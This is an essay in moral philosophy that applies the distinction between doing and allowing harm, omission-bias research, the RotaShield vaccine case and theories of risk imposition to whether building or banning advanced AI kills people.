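Foot compares two rescues. In the first, her case of the jeep and the tide, you can reach five people only by driving over a man trapped on the road. In the second, the road is clear, but saving the five leaves you no time to save another person in danger elsewhere. Most people think you may leave that person to die but may not drive over the man on the road, although both choices are between one death and five.

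Causing a death to save others can be wrong even if the death isn't your aim. Foot thinks it would be wrong to manufacture a substance that would save many people if we knew that making it would expose one person to deadly fumes, even if the poisoning were a side effect. This is the closest of her cases to AI, because AI developers don't want anyone to die either, and the danger comes from making the thing that is supposed to help.

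Even if killing is worse than letting die, that isn't enough to explain why you may not drive over the man to save five others. Shelly Kagan noticed this problem, as MacAskill and Mogensen explain. Driving on kills the man, but it also saves the five, and saving them is something you do. The doctrine of doing and allowing compares doing harm with allowing harm, so it doesn't settle how doing harm compares with doing good.

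To illustrate the gap with invented weights, suppose letting one person die counts 1 against a choice and killing one person counts 20 against it. If actively saving a life counts 20 in favor, driving on to save five people gains 100 and loses 20, so you should run the man over even though killing is twenty times as bad as letting die. If saving a life counts only 1, driving on gains 5 and loses 20, so you should stop.

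Anyone who thinks you must stop therefore also needs the harm-benefit asymmetry, the principle that reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons to give people equal benefits. They then have to explain why doing good should not get the same extra weight as doing harm. MacAskill and Mogensen give an example. You have one vial of a drug and can either use it to save one person or let somebody else use it to save five people you can't reach. If saving a life yourself counted 20 times as much as letting someone be saved, you should use the vial yourself. That is clearly wrong, so bringing about a benefit seems to matter no more than allowing it.

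Building AI may both harm people and save them. A developer could agree that causing deaths is much worse than allowing them, but reply that the company would also be actively curing diseases and preventing pandemics. The doctrine of doing and allowing doesn't answer this reply, but the harm-benefit asymmetry does. The asymmetry is most convincing when the harm and the benefit go to different people, as in Foot's case of a driver who can rescue several people only by running over someone else. It is less convincing when they go to the same person. A surgeon may cut a patient open to save him, and many of the people AI endangers might also live longer because of it.

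### Two drownings in a bathtub

James Rachels gave the best-known argument against the distinction in 1975. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same to his own cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Rachels thinks Jones behaves just as badly as Smith. Since the cases otherwise match, he concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. If most killings are worse, he argues, some other factor such as motive must explain it.

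Some philosophers deny that the cases match, or that the two men are equally bad. Scott Hill observes that Jones could either kill the boy or let him die, whereas Smith never had the option of merely letting him die. Hill adds a third man, who finds his cousin drowning and chooses to kill him rather than let him drown, and judges this man worse than both. Kamm thinks that if killing the man responsible would bring the boy back to life, we could permissibly kill Smith but not Jones. Readers who see no moral difference between the two men may not share this judgment.

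Kagan rejects the doctrine himself, but he also rejects Rachels's inference. If one matched pair could prove that killing is never worse in itself, Foot's two rescues could equally prove that it is. The inference depends on the assumption that a factor that matters at all must make the same difference everywhere, but a factor might multiply the effect of others or matter only in combination with them.

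Foot and Quinn can accept that Smith and Jones are equally bad. Foot says that charity and the special care we owe to children oblige Jones to pull the boy out, so both men fail in a duty and neither has an excuse. Quinn says the doctrine concerns how much it takes to justify an act, rather than how much blame an unjustified act deserves. He compares it to your right to keep people out of your home, which the police can override more easily than other citizens can. Yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse than one by an ordinary burglar.

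Foot and Quinn's replies seem right, and they limit what we can learn about AI from the bathtub example. Smith and Jones have no justification, whereas AI developers claim an enormous one, so the example can't show how many lives AI would have to save to justify the danger it creates. It does suggest that a company that callously let a preventable disaster happen could deserve as much blame as one that callously caused it.

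### Kagan's demand for a reason

Kagan argues in *The limits of morality* (1989) that nobody can defend a coherent constraint against harming. He thinks people who believe in such a constraint must explain why it exists, and that intuitions about cases like the jeep and the boulder don't do this. The obvious explanation is that being harmed is terrible for the victim, but then it is hard to see why morality should forbid a harmful act that leaves fewer people harmed overall.

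For a consequentialist, a death is equally bad whatever its source. In Woollard's own example, Victor loses his life, his family and his plans whether Bob pushes the boulder onto him or merely fails to stop it. It would be strange for Victor to pay to ensure that, if a boulder killed him, nobody had pushed it. Yet the doctrine requires Bob to die rather than push the boulder, while permitting him to save himself rather than stop it. If the difference is worth nothing to Victor, it is unclear for whose sake Bob has to die. Victor might resent the push more because it would wrong him more, but that assumes the doctrine is true, which is the point in dispute.

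A defender can reply that people can have a complaint even when they are no worse off. Suppose a stranger lets himself into your house while you are away, sleeps in the spare room and leaves everything spotless. He hasn't harmed you, but you can still object that he needed your permission. Woollard's idea of belonging explains why, and it extends naturally from houses to bodies. So the doctrine could be about authority rather than welfare. The example doesn't settle the harder question of whether such authority is important enough for Bob to die for it.

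Bennett thinks our intuitions track how hard a harm was to avoid, rather than whether someone caused or allowed it. You can usually avoid killing people easily, while saving them may take great effort or sacrifice. When causing a harm and allowing it are equally hard to avoid, he sees no moral difference between them. He also warns against treating "I could have prevented it" as if it meant "I had nothing to do with it". On this view, developers would often still be more to blame for deaths from AI than for deaths from disease, since it is easy not to build AI and hard to cure every disease. But the difference would shrink for a company that already had a finished system and only had to decide whether to release it.

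Samuel Scheffler's defense of the distinction starts from a different idea, that holding yourself to any moral requirement means taking charge of your own conduct, which is something you do rather than let happen. He concludes that people who treat one another as responsible agents, rather than as instruments for producing good outcomes, must attach special importance to what each person does. If he is right, we can't give up the distinction without giving up much of ordinary moral life. But we can't work out from his argument how much extra weight a caused death should have.

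Consequentialists can also support a rule against causing harm for practical reasons. People who profit from a dangerous act are likely to overrate its benefits, and a firm rule guards against this better than letting them judge each case. AI companies estimate the danger of products they hope to make fortunes from, so the practical case for holding them to such a rule is fairly strong. But a consequentialist would have to set the rule aside if the estimates were reliable and following it would result in more deaths than breaking it.

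Some supporters of faster AI development reject the claim that causing harm is worse than allowing it, especially in the case of AI. Others emphasize AI's potential benefits. Barnett's *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026) defends acceleration largely by its expected effects on billions of people alive today, such as faster medical progress and much greater prosperity. Someone who accepts the harm-benefit asymmetry could expect all of these benefits and still think they don't outweigh the danger. Barnett's conclusion therefore requires either a low estimate of the danger or a reason to reject the asymmetry.

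### Experiments on omission bias

Psychologists have found that people often prefer a harmful omission to a less harmful act, and judge harmful acts more harshly than equally harmful omissions. They call this omission bias. If the doctrine rests on intuitions that come from a bias, perhaps we should not trust those intuitions.

In a classic 1990 study of vaccination, Ritov and Baron asked people to imagine that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could kill some children, and participants gave the highest death rate from the vaccine that they would accept. Anyone who cared only about the child's survival should have accepted any rate below 10 in 10,000. Most people answered well below 9. The median answer was 5, according to *Acts of commission rather than omission*, a blog post that draws on a psychology book. A parent with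 that limit would refuse a vaccine that killed 6 in 10,000 and leave the child facing a risk of 10 in 10,000.

Participants became more reluctant when they learned that the deaths would occur in a "risk group," although the child's overall chance of dying stayed the same and no test could show who belonged to the group. A rule against causing harm doesn't explain this increase, so some of the reluctance must have another source, perhaps discomfort at missing information.

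In a study of blame from about the same time, Spranca, Minsk and Baron described a man named John who wants to beat Ivan at tennis and knows that a certain salad dressing will make Ivan ill. In one ending John recommends the dressing, and in the other he is about to recommend it when Ivan chooses it himself, so John says nothing. Of 33 participants, 10 thought John behaved worse when he recommended the dressing, and none thought he behaved worse when he kept quiet. The other 23 saw no difference, so only a minority showed the bias even here.

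In *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman replicated earlier work on morality and blame, again finding that people judged a harmful act more harshly than a harmful omission. People also attributed more intention to the act, so some participants may have been judging the person's motives, which the doctrine of doing and allowing leaves aside.

*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions (2022)* combines 49 results from 21 samples. The average difference between acts and omissions was 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). If the ratings follow a bell curve, an effect this size means a randomly chosen rating of a harmful act would be harsher than one of a harmful omission about 62% of the time. The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions, and some tests suggested that journals had published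 positive results more readily than negative ones. The effect is probably real but moderate, and findings vary a good deal between studies.

Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, question whether the vaccination studies show a bias at all, and whether any such bias is about omission. One difficulty is that the answer that counts as unbiased is so close to 10 that someone who is confused, or who wants a margin of safety, will probably give a lower number and be counted as biased against acting. Parents may also disbelieve the figures. Asch, Baron and colleagues, in *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, mailed surveys to 200 subscribers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Parents who refused the vaccine showed more omission bias, but they were also more likely to think that vaccinating was the more dangerous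 choice.

A larger study, described in Scientific American, gives a stronger reason to doubt that these experiments measure belief in the doctrine. Researchers asked 2,400 people to imagine a flu with a 10% chance of killing and a vaccine with a 5% chance of killing. Some participants decided for themselves, while others played a parent, a doctor or a medical director. If reluctance to vaccinate came from a rule against harming others, people should have been most reluctant when deciding for others. But participants in all three of these roles chose the vaccine more often than those who decided for themselves.

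These studies can show that many people distinguish causing harm from allowing it, that irrelevant details influence them, and that they sometimes draw the distinction where it makes little sense, but not whether causing harm is worse. Ritov and Baron describe their result as an "overgeneralization" of the distinction to a case where it is irrelevant, so it could still be relevant elsewhere. Most defenders of the doctrine could agree with them about the vaccine, because the same child faces both dangers and the parent's job is to keep her alive. The findings should make us less confident in a vague feeling that building AI is worse than failing to cure disease. They weaken the arguments from authority and imposition only so far as those arguments also rely on intuitions about cases.

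### The withdrawal of RotaShield

Public health officials faced a real version of this problem in 1999. American regulators had licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea in young children, in August 1998. By the following July, they had received 15 reports of vaccinated infants with intussusception, a condition in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised doctors to stop using the vaccine, and in October the manufacturer, Wyeth, withdrew it. Researchers later agreed on an estimate of roughly one extra case for every 10,000 vaccinated infants. Few infants die of the condition if they reach a hospital in time.

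Rotavirus killed perhaps a few dozen American children a year, but Umesh Parashar and colleagues at the CDC estimated in 2003 that it caused about 440,000 deaths a year worldwide, most of them in poor countries. They put a child's chance of dying of it by the age of five at about 1 in 293, or 34 in 10,000. If RotaShield had prevented only half of these deaths, and every case of intussusception had been fatal because no surgeon was available, the vaccine would have saved 17 of every 10,000 children and killed one. But poor countries could not easily adopt a vaccine that the United States had abandoned as unsafe, and its replacements did not arrive until the mid-2000s.

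A consequentialist can see this as large-scale omission bias, in which officials allowed many deaths to avoid causing a much smaller number. She could still defend the decision within the United States, where rotavirus rarely killed and a scandal might have put parents off other vaccines. Someone who believes in a constraint against harming will stress that a doctor who gives the vaccine may kill a healthy infant who would never have caught a fatal infection. But she doesn't have to oppose the vaccine in poor countries. Each child there would have had a much better chance of surviving with it, and parents could have refused it, whereas the man on Foot's road gains nothing from the rescue and has no choice.

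Supporters of AI can fairly cite RotaShield as evidence that refusing to cause harm can be deadly. However, officials knew roughly how dangerous the vaccine was and could stop using it after a few cases, which would be impossible with an existential catastrophe. The vaccine also had a much better ratio of benefit to harm. Even on the pessimistic assumptions above, it would have prevented 17 deaths for each one it caused. In the invented AI example, building AI removes ten percentage points of other risk and adds eight of its own, a ratio of only 1.25 to 1. Someone who thinks causing a death is five times as bad as failing to prevent one could therefore approve of the vaccine and still oppose building AI.

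## Whether stopping AI would itself cause deaths

The case against building AI treats holding back as merely allowing people to die. Some supporters of AI argue instead that a pause or ban does harm, because people would die whom AI would have saved. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Andreessen (2023) gave an early and extreme version of this argument. He predicted that AI could prevent deaths from causes including car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire. He concluded that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, which he called "a form of murder".

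"Murder" is the wrong word because it usually implies an intention to kill, and people who want to slow AI down don't want patients to die. But people can kill without intending to, so the argument can still be made with a milder word. If banning AI kills people, then those who ban it and those who build it may both do harm, and the distinction between doing and allowing no longer obviously favors caution.

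### What a delay might cost

Barnett estimates that a ten-year delay in AI would mean nearly a billion more deaths from disease and ageing. That seems too high. At the current rate of 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die from all causes in ten years. AI could prevent all of those deaths only by ending disease, ageing and accidents almost immediately.

Barnett thinks it would clearly be worth delaying AI by a year to reduce the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not by a decade to reduce it by one. Counting expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive supports both judgments. Each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths, while a year of delay means at most about 62 million. So a delay saves lives on balance if it reduces the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points for each year it lasts, and the threshold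 is lower if AI would take years to cure anything. Barnett doubts that real delays would reduce the risk that much, because he thinks technologies such as planes and anesthesia became safer mainly through widespread use.

A narrower restriction might cause fewer deaths. One reader suggested to Barnett that society could speed up AI tools for biology while slowing down general-purpose models. Barnett replied that medicine depends on progress in the rest of the economy. More money for medical research in 1925 would not have produced widespread MRI scanners, which needed advances in other industries, such as large-scale helium liquefaction. In his view, the general-purpose systems that people fear most would also do the most for medicine. If he is right, any ban that removed the danger would also prevent some cures.

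### The surgeon and the gun

In 2026, commenters under Bostrom's paper argued about who would be responsible for these deaths. One wrote that pausing AI would probably do grave harm to billions of living people. The commenter argued that if they died of cancer after somebody blocked a cure, that person would have harmed them, whatever anyone called it.

A critic replied that the disease would be to blame. The critic argued that you can sue a factory whose pollution gave you cancer, but not a scientist who retired a year before discovering the cure, or an agency that refused to fund the work. The first commenter answered that a government that forces AI companies to stop is like someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head and stops an operation that would have saved you. Both harm you, the commenter said, whereas a scientist who retires merely declines to help. The critic agreed that the gunman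 harms the patient but denied that force was the reason. A surgeon who walks out in the middle of an operation also harms the patient, even though nobody forced him to leave, and forcing a scientist to retire harms the scientist rather than the patients her discoveries might have saved.

The critic later conceded that anyone who dies suffers a harm, and maintained only that people who slow down research are not responsible for it. The critic's complaint was that the word "harm" puts an extra burden of justification on supporters of regulation. The critic would accept that regulation has a "cost" in lives, and credited Bostrom with preferring that word. (Bostrom's abstract does warn that badly implemented pauses "could do more harm than good".)

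Lawsuits are a poor test of who caused a harm. A patient can sue a doctor for an omission, such as failing to treat her, but she usually can't sue a legislature for an act, such as passing a law. The critic is also too quick to attribute the deaths to disease alone. If a thief steals medicine that a friend is bringing you and you die of your illness, the thief has plainly harmed you.

The first commenter's position also has problems. Like the case of Victor and the boulder, "I still died" suggests that the distinction between doing and allowing doesn't matter in the right way to potential victims. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* raises the same objection. But someone killed by AI or by an asteroid has also died. The point may show that deaths from a pause matter as much as deaths from AI. It can't also show that a pause is a kind of killing and deserves special condemnation, because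 that would be true only if the distinction mattered.

Force seems to matter less than the first commenter thinks. If a man bribes the surgeon to leave instead of threatening him, the patient's complaint against the man is just as strong. Threatening the surgeon with a gun gives him a complaint too, since he wanted to operate. Matthew Hanser observes that someone who thwarts a rescue stands in a morally significant relation to both the person who dies and the person who was trying to help. Likewise, AI companies can object that a ban restricts their freedom, and Barnett counts such coercion against a ban, but this doesn't establish whether the ban killed anyone.

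### When interrupting a rescue counts as killing

McMahan (1993), in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, asks when withdrawing aid counts as killing and when it counts as letting die. His answer depends on whether the person withdrawing the aid had supplied it, whether it was already working, and whether it needed anything more from that person. Suppose a boy plugs a leaking dike with his finger, then gets bored and goes home, and the town floods. He has let the townspeople die, because they were safe only as long as he kept helping. Now suppose a worker seals a pipe that is leaking poison into the water supply, then comes back a year later and removes the seal. He kills the people who drink the water, even though he had protected them, because the seal would have kept working without him.

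Removing aid that someone else supplied is harder to excuse than withdrawing one's own. If a stranger drags the boy away from the dike, the stranger can't say that he merely stopped helping, because he was never helping.

Hanser treats preventing a rescue as a separate category. In his example, a car is heading for a cliff, and a rock in its path would stop it. He thinks that someone who moves the rock does harm, even if another person would certainly have moved it otherwise. But he thinks moving the rock is normally no worse than letting the driver die, because it takes away help from someone who was already in danger, whereas killing takes away a life that was going to continue. Hanser suggests that our right to go on living is stronger than our right to life-saving aid, whether others infringe these rights by acting or by doing nothing.

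Hanser holds that someone prevents a rescue only if the rescue was really going to happen. The patient on the operating table was clearly going to be rescued, but this is less clear for someone who might have received a treatment that an AI system might have discovered. If AI would have killed everyone before curing anything, no such rescue was going to happen. A ban could still prevent many rescues, but its opponents can't count every death from disease during the ban as a prevented rescue.

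### Four ways to stop AI

A company that never builds AI merely allows the deaths that AI could have prevented. If this counted as killing, furniture makers, which also never build AI, would be killing the cancer patients it could have saved. The disease would have run its course without the company, as Foot requires for allowing, and the same people would have died if the company had done nearly anything else, as Bennett requires. The company's contribution is a failure to act, so it also counts as allowing on Quinn's account. It counts as allowing on Woollard's account too, because the company has only kept its own money and staff for other purposes.

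Under McMahan's test, a company that abandons an unfinished AI system also lets people die rather than killing them, because the company itself was providing the aid, the aid had not begun to work, and it would have needed further work from the company to succeed. The company is like a swimmer who tows a drowning man partway to shore and then lets go.

There are exceptions. A company that publishes a working treatment and then disables every copy is more like the worker who removes the seal. A company may also have made patients worse off by starting, for example if hospitals relied on its promises and cancelled other research. That would explain why it is so bad for a surgeon to leave halfway through an operation. He has already cut the patient open, and because he agreed to operate, no other surgeon is doing so.

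The accounts disagree about a government that forbids AI development. Passing and enforcing a ban is an action, so on Quinn's view the government does harm if patients die as a result. Bennett's test gives the same answer, since most of the other things the government could do would not stop the companies. On Foot's account, the disease kills the patients and the government only keeps a barrier to it from being put up, so it allows the deaths. For Woollard, it matters whose barrier it is. The firefighter had put up the net for the falling man, but a company's unfinished model doesn't belong to the patients it might help one day, so they have a weaker claim to it than he had to the net.

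McMahan's test doesn't settle the matter either. A ban looks like killing because the government didn't supply the aid. But the aid was also incomplete, so a ban looks more like stopping a fire engine before it leaves the station than like snatching away a net. Hanser's category fits best. A ban that blocks a real cure harms the people who needed it, but this kind of harm is usually no worse than letting them die.

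AI models don't belong to the government, however, so a ban might fall under Hanser's exception for taking away something that isn't yours, as the medicine thief does. But unlike a thief, a government has some legitimate authority over how companies use their property. For example, it can stop a factory from dumping chemicals in a river.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose proposal Bostrom discusses, want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI and the computing infrastructure behind it. How to classify any resulting deaths depends on how a country enforces the ban abroad. A country that refuses to sell its own chips withholds its own help, and so allows any deaths that follow. A country that sabotages foreign data centers prevents other people from carrying out a rescue. Hanser's exception is harder to avoid in this case, because the country has no ordinary authority over the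 foreign companies or their property. If it bombs a data center and kills the staff, it has killed them under every account of the distinction.

### When both sides do harm

Suppose a ban does harm as serious as killing. The consequences depend on who is choosing. In the earlier invented example, AI reduces other dangers from 12% to 2% and adds an 8% danger of its own. Suppose also that each catastrophe someone causes counts five times as much as one they allow. We also assume that a chance of catastrophe counts in proportion to its probability, which some philosophers would dispute.

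| Choice (invented figures, per 100 worlds) | Catastrophes caused | Catastrophes allowed | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company holds back | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| A company builds AI | 8 | 2 | 42 |
| A government permits AI | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| A government bans AI, if blocking a rescue is doing harm | 10 | 2 | 52 |
| A government bans AI, if blocking a rescue is allowing harm | 0 | 12 | 12 |

The company should hold back because 12 is less than 42. How we classify a ban makes no difference here, since a company that holds back isn't banning anything. So even if Andreessen's argument is entirely correct about governments, it doesn't show that any company is permitted to build.

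The government should permit AI on either classification, but the margin is much larger if a ban counts as doing harm. The weights cancel only for someone who must either build AI or forbid it, such as a government with a national AI project and no private developers. Such a government would compare 42 with 52, which puts the options in the same order as the unweighted totals of 10 and 12. These results also depend on the assumption that AI lowers total risk. If AI raised total risk, a government that regarded blocking a rescue as no worse than allowing harm would have reason to ban AI even if it gave no extra weight to harm that people cause.

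So anyone who gives this much weight to causing harm could conclude that companies must not build AI and that governments must not stop them. These views are consistent, just as most people think that breaking a promise to a friend is wrong and that the police should stay out of it. But the combination is strange when the wrong is endangering everyone's life, because preventing people from killing one another is one of the main purposes of government. The table leaves out this purpose and counts people killed by a company's AI as people the government simply failed to help, like the victims of an asteroid.

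### Stopping a rescuer who endangers others

The best reply to the claim that banning AI would kill people is that we may sometimes stop a rescue to protect bystanders. If it is wrong to drive over a man to reach five people trapped by the tide, a police officer may surely stop you from doing it. The five then drown, and the officer has prevented their rescue, but few people would say she murdered them.

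Part of the explanation may be that the driver has lost his right not to be stopped. Philosophers call someone "liable" to defensive harm if harming them in defense of others doesn't wrong them. *In defense of no one* (Bowen, 2025) gives the standard example of culpable aggressors, whom we may harm in self-defense without wronging them. An AI company that knowingly endangers everyone might be liable to a ban, and to the loss of its investment. But patients waiting for a cure have threatened nobody, so the company's liability can't explain why the government may leave them to die.

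The explanation must be that the patients had no right to be saved in that way. Suppose a surgeon is about to save a patient with a kidney he plans to cut out of an unwilling stranger. If you stop him, the patient dies, and her death is a terrible loss. But the kidney was never hers, so you haven't taken away anything she was entitled to. The same would be true of cures that a company could produce only by wrongfully endangering other people.

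This reply works only if the company's conduct is wrong in the first place. Ambulances speed through red lights to save patients and occasionally kill pedestrians, but blocking one to protect pedestrians would be terrible. Supporters of AI can compare it to the ambulance. Opponents can answer that an 8% chance of killing everyone is far worse than the risk from an ambulance, and that nobody has agreed to the rules under which AI companies operate. How we classify the ban can't settle this disagreement, because we must first decide whether the company may impose the risk. If it may, blocking a cure looks much more like stopping the ambulance.

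The reply also applies only to restrictions that the danger requires. If a government banned a system that could design antibiotics and posed no serious danger, it couldn't justify the resulting deaths by pointing to the risk from other systems. If Barnett is right that the useful systems and the dangerous ones are largely the same, restrictions would less often go beyond what the danger requires, but patients would lose more from them.

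### Whether governments answer to the same rule

Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argued in a 2005 paper about the death penalty that the distinction between acts and omissions makes little sense for governments, which are always choosing one policy over another. A government that permits AI has a policy on AI, as does one that bans it. This seems a good reason to hold governments responsible for either choice, but it doesn't follow that they cause every death they could have prevented. When a stricter law would have prevented a murder, it is still the murderer, not the government, who killed the victim.

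Treating a law's indirect effects as killings would also make governing almost impossible. A fuel tax or a new road changes who lives and dies for decades, in ways nobody can predict. Unruh defends the doctrine of doing and allowing against the objection that it has implausible implications for indirect, long-term harm. Any successful defense will have to relax the rule against doing harm for remote effects, and it would then be unfair to relax it for deaths that follow from building AI but not for deaths that follow from banning it. Deaths from an AI that attacks people directly are different because they don't depend on a long chain of other people's choices.

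Governments also have powers and duties that companies lack. They may quarantine a healthy traveller who has been near an infection, and they can claim to act for the people they restrict. A private citizen who wrecked a data center to protect the world could not claim that. But most governments accept some responsibility for their citizens' health, whereas a furniture maker has no special duty to cancer patients. A government that bans AI therefore owes more to the patients who lose out than a company that never built AI would. It should pay for other research into their diseases and lift the ban once the danger no longer justifies it.

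## How a rule against causing harm applies to risks

Developers who build advanced AI may never harm anyone. In the invented example, AI kills nobody in 92 of every 100 worlds, and in those worlds the developers break no rule against killing. Anyone who thinks that building AI violates a constraint therefore needs a rule against risk imposition, or exposing other people to a chance of harm, and a good rule of this kind is hard to find.

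A rule against causing harm can't forbid every risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that driving a friend to the airport could kill a pedestrian, yet we think it permissible. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, says that even crossing a street has a minute chance of starting a global catastrophe, citing the wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 that led to the First World War. But the rule can't forbid only actions that are certain to cause harm. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, which proposes training AI systems to obey absolute prohibitions, notes that forbidding only those actions would permit very high risks of killing. For example, a man could fire into a crowd with his eyes shut without breaking the rule, because he might miss everybody.

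### The charge of hypocrisy

Decker uses this difficulty against deontologists who oppose AI. He says AI would only raise the possibility that people die, as do driving to work and talking to someone when you might have the flu. Deontologists accept those risks, so he thinks they can hardly reject AI without hypocrisy. If they reply that the AI risk is much larger, he says they are arguing about numbers and have "acceded to consequentialism".

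That last step is a mistake, because non-consequentialists can care about probabilities too. You can think that a doctor may prescribe a drug with a one-in-a-million chance of killing the patient, but not one with a one-in-three chance for the same complaint, and still think that she may not kill one patient to save two others.

The risks also differ enormously in size. By the figures MacAskill and Mogensen cite, the average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in a thousand are fatal, so a driver has roughly a 1% chance of ever being in a fatal accident. An 8% chance of killing eight billion people comes to 640 million expected deaths.

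The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's reply depends less on the size of the risk. He proposes that you may expose someone to a risk just when the risk belongs to a wider social practice that shares out risks fairly and benefits her. Driving more or less passes this test. Drivers endanger one another, but they all get to work, and even people who never drive depend on deliveries and ambulances. Licences, speed limits and compulsory insurance help keep the arrangement fair.

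AI doesn't fit this pattern well. The people an AI company endangers don't impose a comparable risk on the company, and they have no say in how large the risk is. Decker could answer that everyone would share in the cures. If the cures are as valuable as he hopes, AI might work to each person's advantage, which is half of what Hansson requires. AI would still need something like the rules of the road to meet the other half. So Hansson's principle doesn't rule out AI permanently, but it explains how someone can consistently drive a car and protest against AI.

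### A limit on the probability of harm

One way to avoid both extremes is to set a limit, so that an act is permissible only if its chance of killing an innocent person is below, say, 5%. But any such limit seems arbitrary, since it is hard to see why a 4.9% risk should be permissible and a 5.1% risk forbidden.

In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney tries to derive a limit on risk from a principle that is very hard to reject. The principle is that you should choose an option if it is at least as likely as the alternative to reach any given standard, and more likely to reach some. Suppose you have a ticket to a game, but you may have promised to help your friend Petunia paint her house that afternoon. If you believe in an absolute duty to keep promises, the best outcome is keeping a promise you made and the worst is breaking it. The outcomes where you made no promise rank in between,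 and of those you prefer watching the game to painting. If there is a 50% chance that you promised, painting gives you even odds of the best and third-best outcomes, while going to the game gives you even odds of the second-best and the worst. By this principle, it seems you must paint. If the chance that you promised is below 50%, the argument no longer works.

This limit isn't arbitrary, but in simple cases like this one it is very lax. Tarsney concedes that a judge shouldn't feel free to punish a defendant who has a 49% chance of being innocent. He treats the result as a minimum that deontologists can strengthen on other grounds. For a risk of killing everyone, nearly all of the restriction would have to come from those other grounds.

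Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raise a deeper problem for a limit of any size. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop a skier only by shooting him. You accept that you may kill a deliberate attacker to save his victims, but must never kill someone who endangers others innocently. You don't know whether either skier realizes what he is doing. Suppose the limit is 5% and each skier has a 3% chance of being innocent. Considered separately, each shooting is permitted. But if their chances are independent, the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.97², or about 5.9%, so you may not shoot both.

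The same arithmetic applies to an AI company that plans two releases, each with an independent 3% chance of causing a catastrophe. Each release is within a 5% limit, but the combined risk is 5.9%, which exceeds it. A company that judges each release separately can evade the limit by dividing a dangerous product into smaller steps. If it judges them together, it has to decide how many future releases to include, and the limit provides no basis for that choice.

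*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch 2008) defends limits by applying them to each potential victim separately. On this view, you may shoot both skiers because neither faces more than a 3% chance of being innocent and killed by you. Michael Huemer objects that this favors spreading risks. Under a 5% limit, you could expose a thousand strangers to a 4% chance of death each, which would kill about forty, but you couldn't expose one stranger to a 6% chance. Huemer, like Jackson and Smith, also points out that the original problem returns when the same person faces several risks. This applies to AI releases because each one endangers the same eight billion people. After two releases with a 3% risk each, every one of them has faced a 5.9% risk.

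Tarsney himself argues that deontologists should judge one choice at a time. On his view, you may shoot both skiers, even with a single bullet, because you are still making two decisions. But if your only bullet must hit both skiers or neither, you face one decision with a 5.9% risk, and you may not fire. He admits that this is very counterintuitive. Likewise, a company may release two models if it can release them separately, but not if it can only release them together, even though the danger to everyone else is the same.

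### Ignoring small risks

Another proposal is to treat very small risks as if they were zero. This would explain why we may drive to the shops. Its weakness is that the number of potential victims makes no difference once the probability is small enough. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine that you are about to press a button for some modest benefit, knowing that it has a chance, just small enough to ignore, of killing one person. If you then learn that it has the same chance of killing a million people, surely you should reconsider pressing it.

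Lazar raises a further objection in *Duty and Doubt*. Suppose a firefighter wants to burn off some dry brush and may ignore any possibility with a probability below 1%. She can't ignore the possibility that the weather will turn against her. But she could divide it into many narrower ones, such as the wind rising by a particular amount and shifting to the west, until each was below 1% and could be ignored. An AI company could do the same with an 8% risk of catastrophe by listing a hundred ways its system might go wrong.

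Barrington proposes rounding the expected harm rather than the probability. If we round to the nearest whole death, a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person becomes zero and we can ignore it. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people is 8,000 expected deaths, which we can't ignore. This works well for the button case. But someone could still divide an act that is certain to kill one person into a thousand acts, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing the death, and each would round to zero. Barrington suggests making the rounding finer as a person's risks add up. That seems sensible, but it means we can't judge a risky act without knowing what risks the same person has already taken.

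### Lazar's method

Seth Lazar thinks deontologists should give up limits and borrow from decision theory, the study of how to choose when you don't know what will happen. Its standard rule is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results and choose the act with the highest total. Deontologists usually distrust this rule because it resembles consequentialism. Lazar replies that the values can measure choice-worthiness, which is how strongly moral reasons favor or oppose an act if things turn out a certain way, rather than how good the outcomes are. Those reasons can include the fact that you would be the one who killed.

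In Foot's jeep case, with the earlier weights of 20 for killing a person and 1 for saving a life, driving on to rescue the five has an expected choice-worthiness of 5 − 20p, where p is the probability of killing the man on the path. You must still stop if his death is certain, but if he has a 90% chance of jumping clear, the total is +3 and you may drive on. The break-even point is a 25% risk of killing him. It would be 5% if only one person were drowning, and very small if you were driving to buy chocolate.

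So the acceptable risk depends on what is at stake, and the only number anyone has to choose in advance is the weight on killing. Lazar's method also avoids most of the problem raised by the skiers example. If each of two risky acts is worth its risk, doing both will normally be worth the combined risk, because the expected benefits add up along with the expected harms. An AI company would gain nothing by splitting up its releases.

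This also answers Decker. A deontologist who uses Lazar's method argues about numbers all the time but still refuses to kill one person to save five. Lazar also departs from consequentialism by letting people decline the best option when it would require too great a sacrifice from them.

The method is harder to combine with an absolute rule against killing. If killing counts infinitely against an act, so does any chance of killing, and the rule again forbids everything. Some philosophers avoid this by capping the value of good results. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saving lives never counts more than 100 in favor of an act, however many people you save, while killing an innocent person counts 1,000 against it. You may then never do something that is certain to kill an innocent person, but you may take up to a 10% risk of killing one if enough lives depend on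 it.

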